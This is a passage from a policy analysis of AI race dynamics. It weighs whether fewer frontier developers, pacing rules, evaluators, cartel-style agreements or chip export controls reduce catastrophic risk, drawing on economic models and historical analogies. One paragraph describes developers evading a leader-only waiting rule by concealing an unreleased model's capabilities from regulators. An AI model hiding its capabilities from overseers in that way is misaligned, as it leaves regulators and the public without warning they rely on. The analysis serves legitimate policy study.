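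Sacks is also closer to one form of pacing than his hostility suggests. Leicht describes him as sceptical about recursive self-improvement and in favour of using more computing power for products and less for a process that might get out of control. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might make a similar shift. If every developer did this, it would amount to an input limit, though Leicht warns that such limits seem fairly easy to game.

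The critics' best evidence is Amodei's own statement in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. He may only have meant that a careful company wouldn't lose ground to a careless one. But if all the leaders keep their commercial advantage, challengers like the follower in the example never catch up. Companies at the frontier will find it much easier to agree on a rule that slows everyone, so legislators who want open competition should look closely at which companies a rule covers.

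Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objects to any slowdown. *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he urged the industry to run as fast as it can. He also has a financial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 the White House produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei's first step is embedded evaluators, and he says the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry."

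Advocating evaluators is a weaker commitment than requiring them. Two months later, Amodei was still asking Congress to make every frontier company admit evaluators, which would probably have been unnecessary if the accord had already bound the companies. On evaluators, the accord appears to commit the companies to little that they could not later abandon.

Evaluators also don't limit the number of developers or their pace. A company can let in a team from METR, the nonprofit that assesses Anthropic, and keep training models as fast as before. But evaluators would make a later limit on pace easier to enforce, because only someone inside a company can see whether its researchers are using a new model during the waiting period.

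The administration has shown little enthusiasm for going further. Parekh writes that Washington called the idea of pacing a hoax soon after the September essay, although Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed it within hours. By December, Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

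### More leaders to slow

If pacing helps followers catch up, it increases the number of developers at the frontier. In the example, one leader becomes two after a year. A third developer that started a year behind the leader would join them a year later, bringing the number from one to three without any new company entering the market.

Voluntary pacing gets harder as the number of leaders grows. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the employees' statement, said that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Anthropic's position is consistent with this, since it will wait 14 days alone but wants a law before it waits two or three months. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. That pressure would probably grow if six companies were level instead of three, because each would fall behind more rivals by waiting.

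A binding law would solve much of this problem, but more leaders would also make it harder to apply. If only the best model triggers the wait, regulators must decide which model is best, and in November 2026 the second- and third-ranked companies were two points apart on Artificial Analysis's index. When models are that close, a small change in the tests could change which company has to wait.

A rule that applies only to leaders also gives companies a reason to come second. A developer whose unreleased model would take the lead could avoid the wait by hiding the model's capabilities or by stopping just below the threshold. Stopping would slow development as intended, but hiding the capabilities would leave the public with less warning than before. Evaluators could detect this only if they were already working inside the company, so inspections, at least, would have to cover close followers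 as well as the leader.

Legislators could combine the two versions. Every developer within a year of the frontier would have to admit evaluators and pass the same safety tests, but only those within, say, two months of the best model would have to observe the waiting period. A follower could then catch up without escaping scrutiny. This would require a reliable measure of the gap between models. Two months of progress is only a little over two points on Epoch AI's scale, and its scores have a margin of error of several points.

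Governments may still limit the number of developers if they don't have a workable alternative ready. Leicht expects politicians to want slower progress soon, as incidents continue and more of them hear about recursive self-improvement. He warns that without a better method, they will resort to a blunt one, such as shutting down "a lab or two".

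## Does a smaller number lower the danger?

Formal models of AI races mostly support the claim that fewer developers mean less danger. They also suggest that removing a developer helps most when there are already few, so going from three to two helps far more than going from ten to nine. But some reasonable changes to the assumptions reverse these results. A rule that slows everyone can also reduce the danger much more than removing one developer. There is indirect evidence from price-fixing experiments and the history of banking, and a little direct evidence from AI companies' own policies.

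### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

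A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ measures how much ability counts compared with recklessness. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by skimping on safety, but if μ is 5, two teams are usually too far apart in ability for skimping to close the gap.

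Armstrong and colleagues consider three situations: the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each knows only its own; or each knows everyone's. In the simplest case, where they know nothing, a team that lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the team gains εse/μ. But if it does win, the chance of a disaster is higher by ε, and it wins one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives s = μ/(en), and the chance of a disaster is

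1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness.

The table applies their formulas to moderate hostility (e = 0.5).

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
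| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams lower the risk in only one case, when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. Strong teams then expect to win and take full precautions, so a disaster can happen only if a weak team wins, which is less likely against four rivals than against one. But at this level of hostility, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, by which point the risk with two teams has already fallen to about 5%.

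Real developers know a lot about each other's released systems but much less about unreleased ones, so they fall somewhere between the last two rows. In the model, having fewer developers lowers the danger in that range unless a developer gains very little from being reckless.

The model leaves out a lot, however. In the model, there is one race with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. A merger removes a team without making the other one stronger, and a sole team takes every precaution, which a real monopolist might not.

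### The lead over second place

When every team's capability is known, the leading team can give up some of its lead to be safer. If the teams are maximally hostile to each other, a team that is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without letting the runner-up overtake it. If they are less hostile, the runner-up is less willing to risk a disaster to win, so the leader can be more careful.

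If n capabilities fall uniformly at random between 0 and 1, they divide that range into n + 1 gaps of equal average size. The expected lead is therefore 1/(n + 1).

| Teams | Expected lead | Average increase if one team leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.33 | The remaining team needs no lead |

Going from three teams to two widens the lead about nine times as much as going from ten to nine. Going from two to one has the largest effect, because a sole developer can be as careful as it likes and still come first. This last step is also the one that people who fear concentrated power object to most.

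The averages also don't show that the effect depends on which team leaves. With three teams, the expected gaps between first and second and between second and third are both 0.25. If either the leader or the weakest team leaves, the expected lead is still 0.25. It widens, to 0.5, only if the runner-up leaves.

A barrier to entry that keeps out weak developers therefore does not increase the leader's safety margin. If the six developers just behind the top three had all shut down in late 2026, the leader would not have gained any time. A newcomer reduces the lead only if it ranks in the top two. If its capability were also a random draw, it would have a 67% chance of doing so when joining a field of two and a 20% chance when joining a field of nine.

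Developers' capabilities are probably closer together than the formula implies. It treats them as random draws, but developers buy the same chips, hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods.

### Assumptions that reverse the result

A long lead makes a race safer only if the laggard accepts losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that can either use a risky new technology at once or wait until they understand it better. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises as it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety to try to win, and the danger falls as it catches up. Merging the leading developers could therefore increase the danger if it left a capable and very hostile rival trailing behind.

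Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two rivals have little reason to cut corners on safety if a small lead barely improves the chance of winning, but they have strong reason to if it nearly decides the race, and the risk is then usually much higher. By this reasoning, a market where customers can easily switch to a later model may be safer than one with fewer developers where the first to arrive keeps all the customers.

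The effect of information depends on the same assumption. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree, but they find that seeing a rival's capabilities is safer than guessing at them, unless small leads are decisive. Their example is the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States rushed to build missiles. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

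In both of these models, the teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other. Real developers watch one another for years. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology that might destroy them both, where each can stop for good at any time. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may race forever, and disaster is then certain, so even a limit of two developers can be too high. The argument that firms will stop if they can see each other also applies to more than two, because each knows that the others will notice when it stops.

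In a later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can slow down and speed up again. They race when the danger is low. When it is high, they hold back without any agreement, because neither wants to lose its future profits. At levels in between, they may do either. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since each can build a lead before the other reacts.

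The danger also depends on the resources available to each developer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited supply of resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same supply among more firms shifts it towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them whether or not they took part.

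Dziuda concludes in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that governments could limit the number of competitors and then give the remaining ones more resources, so that they can pursue both progress and safety. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, so people who mainly want to delay it would not like this policy.

### What one fewer developer is worth

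Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of the number of developers while AI takes over AI research. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning the market, but a catastrophe would ruin every developer, and each considers only its own share of that loss.

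With N developers, each will accept another month's delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total potential gain. With Gan's figures, the threshold is 5.0% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. If one rule bound all the developers, the threshold would be 0.25%, because none could gain on the others by hurrying.

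| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, if arriving first mattered half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| Three, under a common rule with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three, under a common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

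The 75% is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that three developers would race at the assumed speed. The differences between the rows are more informative. Going from three developers to two removes 22 percentage points of risk, while keeping all three and delaying them by a year under a common rule removes 28.

In Gan's model, a fifth developer adds no risk because four already put as much computing power into research as the model allows. By the same formula, nine developers would be no more dangerous than four, so closing five of the nine would not reduce the risk. However, this assumes that adding a developer doesn't in itself add danger. When Gan gives each developer its own hazard, the total risk rises with every developer from one to five.

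One of Gan's results goes against the usual advice to keep discoveries secret. If every developer immediately published everything it learned, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, however many there were. Gan accepts that in practice publication would be delayed, developers would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also read what was published.

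### Agreements among two and among four

Economists have a simple way to test whether an agreement can last. Suppose n firms sell the same product and share a monopoly profit by all charging a high price. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one round, after which they retaliate and nobody earns anything. Let δ be the value today of a dollar in the next round, taking account of the chance that there won't be one. If the total profit is 1 per round, keeping the agreement is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) to each firm, while breaking it is worth 1. The agreement therefore lasts if

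δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms can sustain an agreement only if δ, the weight each gives to future profits, is at least 0.5. Three firms need 0.67 and nine need 0.89. Larger groups need more patience because each member gets a smaller share of the profit and so has less to lose by cheating.

A round lasts as long as it takes to discover cheating and respond. Suppose AI developers discount the future at 50% a year, perhaps because they expect the race to end soon. Two developers could keep such an agreement if they discovered cheating within about 17 months. Three developers would have to discover it within about ten months, and nine developers within less than three months. Nine developers whose inspectors catch a violation in two months are therefore better placed to keep the agreement than two developers whose inspectors need two years.

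Laboratory experiments support the idea that the number of firms matters. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran their own, in which two, three, four or five participants played firms in otherwise similar markets. Each decided how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The study compared total output with what a cartel would produce and what firms would produce if each maximized its own profit. For example, if production is free and the price is $100 minus the number of units sold, a perfect cartel would produce 50 units in total. Firms maximizing their own profits would produce about 67 units in total if there were two, 75 if there were three and 80 if there were four.

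Huck and colleagues found some collusion between two firms. Groups of three tended to produce as much as firms would if each acted only in its own interest. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at least that much.

When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let participants play for 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually learned to collude, but none of the four-firm markets colluded permanently. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several other studies with similar results, though in one of them the difference between two and three firms was not significant when the participants were managers.

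In most of these experiments, participants could not talk to each other. Fonseca and Normann (2012) let some groups communicate and found that talking helped medium-sized groups most, because pairs could often collude without it. If this also applies to AI developers, giving four of them a legal way to talk might achieve as much as merging them into two.

### From prices to precautions

Some safety agreements are easier to keep than price-fixing agreements, and others are harder. A firm that undercuts a cartel can take the whole market, but a developer that secretly skips a month of testing gains only a month. If cheating brought in an extra 5% of the industry's profit for one round and the agreement then collapsed as before, nine developers would need a δ of only 0.31, less than two firms need in the price game.

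A developer that cheats on a safety agreement also endangers itself, unlike a cartel member that cuts its price. And developers could ask the government to help enforce the agreement, whereas a cartel has to hide from the government.

On the other hand, a skipped safety test is much harder to spot than a price cut. Retaliation would also be more harmful. A price war against a cheater benefits customers, but developers that retaliated by dropping their own precautions would put everybody in danger. If the cheater's lead became permanent, the other developers would have no later chance to punish it.

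The experimental results therefore seem most relevant to unspoken restraint, where each developer holds back in the hope that the others will too. Two companies might manage this, but four probably wouldn't. The results are much less relevant to a written agreement with inspectors.

A few experiments have come closer to AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves increased a winner's chance of losing everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants took about as many risks at 90% as at 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In an analysis not planned in advance, people were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their rival had just done so or they had fallen behind.

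This fits the claim that competition leads people to cut precautions, but the game never had more than two players, and a risk endangered only the player who took it. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with language models and ran races with up to five players. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with group size. This is weak evidence either way, because some of the models were poor at keeping track of the game.

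### Banks with something to lose

Banking is a useful comparison because governments have long restricted entry to it, partly for safety. The economist Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that protection from competition had made American banks careful. A bank's licence was valuable while few others could get one, and a bank that failed would lose it. If a gamble would earn $50 million but carried a 10% chance of ruin, a protected bank with future profits worth $1 billion would refuse it, because the expected loss is $100 million. If competition cut those future profits to $200 million, the expected loss would fall to $20 million and the bank would accept.

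Keeley found that large American banks with more market power held more capital relative to their assets. They also paid less interest on big uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló described how less competition can make banks riskier. Banks with few competitors charge more for loans. Their borrowers then need higher returns to repay them, so they choose riskier projects, and more of them default. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) also accounted for the income that banks earn from loans that are repaid, which competition reduces. In their model, the risk of a bank failing can fall at first as the number of banks grows and then rise.

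Later evidence has not settled the matter. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017) found that when American states let in banks from other states, the banks facing more new competition became riskier. But Zigraiova and Havranek (2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little effect of competition on stability in either direction. Canada, where six banks dominate, had no bank failures in 2008, while all three of Iceland's big banks collapsed within days of each other that year.

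Keeley's argument only partly applies to AI. A developer that expects large future profits has a reason to avoid a scandal or accident that would ruin it alone, but less reason to avoid a catastrophe that a rival might cause anyway, since its own caution would not save its profits. This favours having very few developers, or a rule that binds them all, over merely protecting existing developers from newcomers.

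Boyd and De Nicoló's argument may also have a counterpart in AI, because if a few developers charged high prices, some customers would turn to cheaper open-weight models with weaker safeguards. A government that relied on one developer would also find it hard to shut that developer down after an accident, as with banks that are too big to fail.

### Precautions that depend on rivals

Several developers' safety policies allow them to take fewer precautions if other developers do. Under its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to check first that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

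In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and said they would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its broader promise to hold models back until its safeguards were ready, reasoning that the world might be less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on.

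The arithmetic in this reasoning is correct. If one reckless developer already creates a 50% chance of disaster, a second developer with a 5% risk of its own adds only 2.5 percentage points. But every developer can reason the same way, so a single careless company could weaken precautions at all the others.

More developers make it more likely that at least one will release a dangerous model without proper safeguards. If each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, each of three developers faces a 19% chance that at least one rival will. With nine developers, the chance is 57%. But these policies concern only rivals with dangerous models, so developers a year behind would have little effect until they caught up.

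The company leaders talk the same way. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would also prefer that but thought it would be very hard to enforce.

The effect of rivalry on what the companies do is less clear. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a growing number of reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. But it also argues that fierce competition should increase spending on safety for many kinds of accident, because safety is often hard to separate from quality. Companies also sometimes act without waiting for their rivals, as OpenAI did when it stopped training in July 2026 and Anthropic did with its 14-day wait.

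According to Gan, six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. This is some evidence that six companies can agree on such measures. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, and a developer would gain most by cheating on a limit of that kind.

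## Can the number be held down?

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American, but four of the nine developers within about a year of the lead in mid-2026 were Chinese. If the United States had merged its own five into one, the world would still have had five. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had already observed in its evaluation of a Moonshot model released in November 2025 that more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. An American limit makes much difference only if the developers it doesn't bind are far behind or can't speed up.

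### What outsiders do when members hold back

In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia cut its oil output from about 10 million barrels a day to under 4 million to keep prices up. Producers outside the OPEC cartel, such as Britain and Norway, pumped more, and Saudi Arabia abandoned the cuts at the end of 1985. Economists call the share of a cut that outsiders offset "leakage".

Suppose outsiders supply a share s of the market. For each 1% rise in price, they raise their output by η% and buyers cut their purchases by ε%. Leakage is then

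ηs / (ηs + ε).

If η is 2 and ε is 1, outsiders with a tenth of the market cancel 17% of the members' cut, and outsiders with half the market cancel 50%. If outsiders can expand twice as readily, the figures rise to 29% and 67%.

The formula fits the sale of AI models fairly well. If American developers offered less, some customers would pay Alibaba or Moonshot instead, and those companies could spend the money on training. But the danger depends mostly on the best model anyone has, so how far an outsider is from the frontier matters more than its market share.

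Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months of ordinary progress away for a leading group, and an outsider is eight months behind, roughly where CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. If the group agrees to work at half speed, it will need 48 months, but the outsider, working at its usual speed, will need only 32. The capability then arrives only eight months later than it would have without the agreement, although the group has delayed its own progress by 24 months.

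More generally, if the capability is D months away, the outsider is g months behind and its speed is v (where 1 is normal), the time gained is

(D + g)/v − D,

up to the full amount that the leaders gave up.

| Outsider's speed | Outsider draws level after | Someone has the capability after | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11 months | 26 months | 2 months |
| 1 | 16 months | 32 months | 8 months |
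| 0.8 | 27 months | 40 months | 16 months |
| 0.6 | Too late to matter | 48 months | 24 months |

The leaders would probably abandon the agreement once the outsider caught up. In the second row, if they returned to full speed after 16 months, the world would still gain the eight months, but evenly matched rivals would then be racing each other, and no leader would have time to spare.

A limit can also change how fast an outsider progresses. The outsider might gain customers and staff from the companies that hold back, but if it progresses partly by copying the leaders, it has less to copy when they slow down.

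### How far behind the followers are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The Information, as cited by Parekh, reported that DeepSeek's researchers put the lag at about three to six months in October 2026.

According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. But the average difference in score was 8 points, which would be nearly seven months at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a follower's score rarely matches any earlier leader's. An analyst can compare the follower with the next model above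 or below, or fit smooth lines to both sets of scores, and each method gives a different number of months.

Percentages are even less helpful. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index as showing a 2.7% gap between US and Chinese models. But if the best models have similar scores, a small difference can represent many months of work.

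The most recent evidence is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It reached the level of an earlier American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Reports of its score on Artificial Analysis's index conflict. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives 55 on the day of release, three points behind the best model. In December EconoTimes gave 46 or 47, 11 or 12 points behind the leaders. Both figures are well above 32, the score of the best DeepSeek and Z.ai models.

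The gap may be wider in the skills that worry governments most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July, was significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models. Four to eight months seems a fair estimate of the general gap in late 2026.

China is much further behind in computing capacity. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many Huawei chips would fill them. The result was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site. Epoch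 AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

But Chinese developers don't train only in China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, estimates that they have remote access to the equivalent of a million H100s in foreign data centres this year, about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million.

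### How methods and abilities spread

Followers can stay within months of the lead with far fewer chips partly because they don't have to discover everything themselves. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with an account of how to train one. Just knowing that a method works lets a follower skip many of the experiments that failed.

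People carry this knowledge between companies too. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and in 2025 Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. A strict numerical limit could make such moves more common. If a government closed four frontier developers, thousands of people who know how to train frontier models would need new jobs, and some might find them abroad.

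Theft can help a follower catch up much faster. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese firms. Files like those save a rival some engineering, but stolen weights would give it the leader's model at once. In the example above, an outsider that stole the weights on the first day and kept working at normal speed would reach the dangerous capability after 24 months, so the agreement would gain no time.

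Developers can also train a model on a rival's answers, which is called distillation and doesn't require breaking into the rival's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic began policing it much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers told The Information that the companies' newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give worse answers to suspicious accounts. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible, which implies that it saves Chinese developers between three and six months.

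A developer can deny accounts to distillers and guard its weights, but it can't make a published method secret again or recall weights it has released. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and anyone who has copied them can keep improving the model even if Moonshot later joins an agreement to stop.

### Would a single Western project calm China or alarm it?

Hadshar and Davidson, in a paper for Forethought, treat the size of the American lead as the main influence on how hard the two countries race. A merger that pooled American chips might widen that lead, leaving more time for caution when AI first became extremely dangerous.

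The same merger could also alarm China. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and the merged project works 25% faster than the separate companies did. If China carries on as before, the US lead grows to 14 months after two years. If China merges its own developers and gets the same boost, the US lead in capability still equals eight months of progress at the old pace, but China can now make that progress in 6.4 months. Both countries then reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and the United States has less time for caution than if nobody had merged.

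China could respond with more determined theft, and Hadshar and Davidson also mention a blockade of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips come from. Their best guess is that a single Western project would intensify the race.

A large lead reassures the country that has it but frightens its rival, particularly if the rival expects the leader to use AI for domination. Whether China tries harder or gives up depends on whether it thinks it can still catch up and what it expects to happen if it doesn't. A merged project that announced how it would share the benefits and let foreigners check its precautions would probably cause less alarm than one that politicians had promoted as a way to beat China.

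Hadshar and Davidson also say they could be wrong if China lacks the chips to speed up as much as the United States, because centralising would then widen the US lead and reduce racing. They wrote this in 2024, and the figures for Horinger make it more plausible. But a chip shortage that limits China's ability to train models does not prevent theft or a blockade.

### What held down the number of nuclear states

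In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

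The number of countries with nuclear weapons stayed low because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make, not because bomb designs were secret. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published information, and they produced a credible design in under three years. But a weapon also needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large industrial plants, and few companies supply the equipment.

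Advanced AI chips are similarly hard to make, so AI partly shares this condition. But the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls every year as methods improve, while physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs (international inspectors treat eight kilograms as enough). A finished model is also easy to copy, whereas a country that steals a bomb design must still obtain the plutonium for each bomb.

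Inspectors can detect nuclear programmes from their plants, traces of radioactive material and the shock waves from tests. The largest AI data centres are at least as conspicuous as those plants, as the study of Horinger shows, and they use a lot of electricity. But a photograph of cooling towers doesn't reveal whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't know how China uses its computing power unless the companies that supply it check who their customers are.

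Bargains did as much as scarcity to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and promised not to build any. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear states would work towards disarmament. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, while Taiwan and South Korea dropped weapons programmes under American pressure. Many other countries never had much interest in nuclear weapons.

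Anyone offering a similar bargain for AI would have to promise outsiders a share of the benefits and some protection from whoever controlled the frontier models. Countries also have more reason to want frontier AI than nuclear weapons, because AI earns money. MacAskill's draft treaty offers profits and access to models, but the two leading countries have no such agreement. More modestly, IFP (2026) recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

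In the nuclear case, determined rivals were the hardest to stop. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the American programme, tested its first bomb in August 1949, when the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date. Britain, France and China followed by 1964, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. American policy was much more successful at stopping countries such as Sweden and South Korea from getting the bomb later. A limit on the number of AI developers might likewise keep out latecomers but fail to stop an early rival such as China, which already has four of the leading developers.

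### The strongest case for controlling chips

A few companies control essential steps in making AI chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has never been allowed to sell them to China. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The United States has restricted sales of the chips themselves to China since 2022. In May 2025 it had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

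These restrictions have left Huawei far behind Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's chips will provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Memory is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's total computing power would then be about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would reach only about 11%.

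China would gain a great deal if the controls ended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than the country could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029.

The largest loophole, Chinese developers' use of chips abroad, also began to close in November 2026 under a new American rule. Data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil now need a licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users, and existing ones have 90 days to get it. Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 largely on chips outside China. It has already dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia, Parekh reports. EconoTimes expects the limits to lengthen the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

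Anthropic argues that tightening chip controls and stopping distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from this policy, but the figures on chip production come from researchers who have no such stake.

In the earlier example, suppose the controls lengthened the outsider's lag from eight months to 18. The leaders' agreement would then gain 18 months even if the outsider worked at full speed. If the controls also cut its speed to 80% of that, the agreement would gain the full 24.

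### The strongest case that controls only delay entry

Chip controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia's chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, Chinese companies can already train very large models without Nvidia's chips, though less efficiently.

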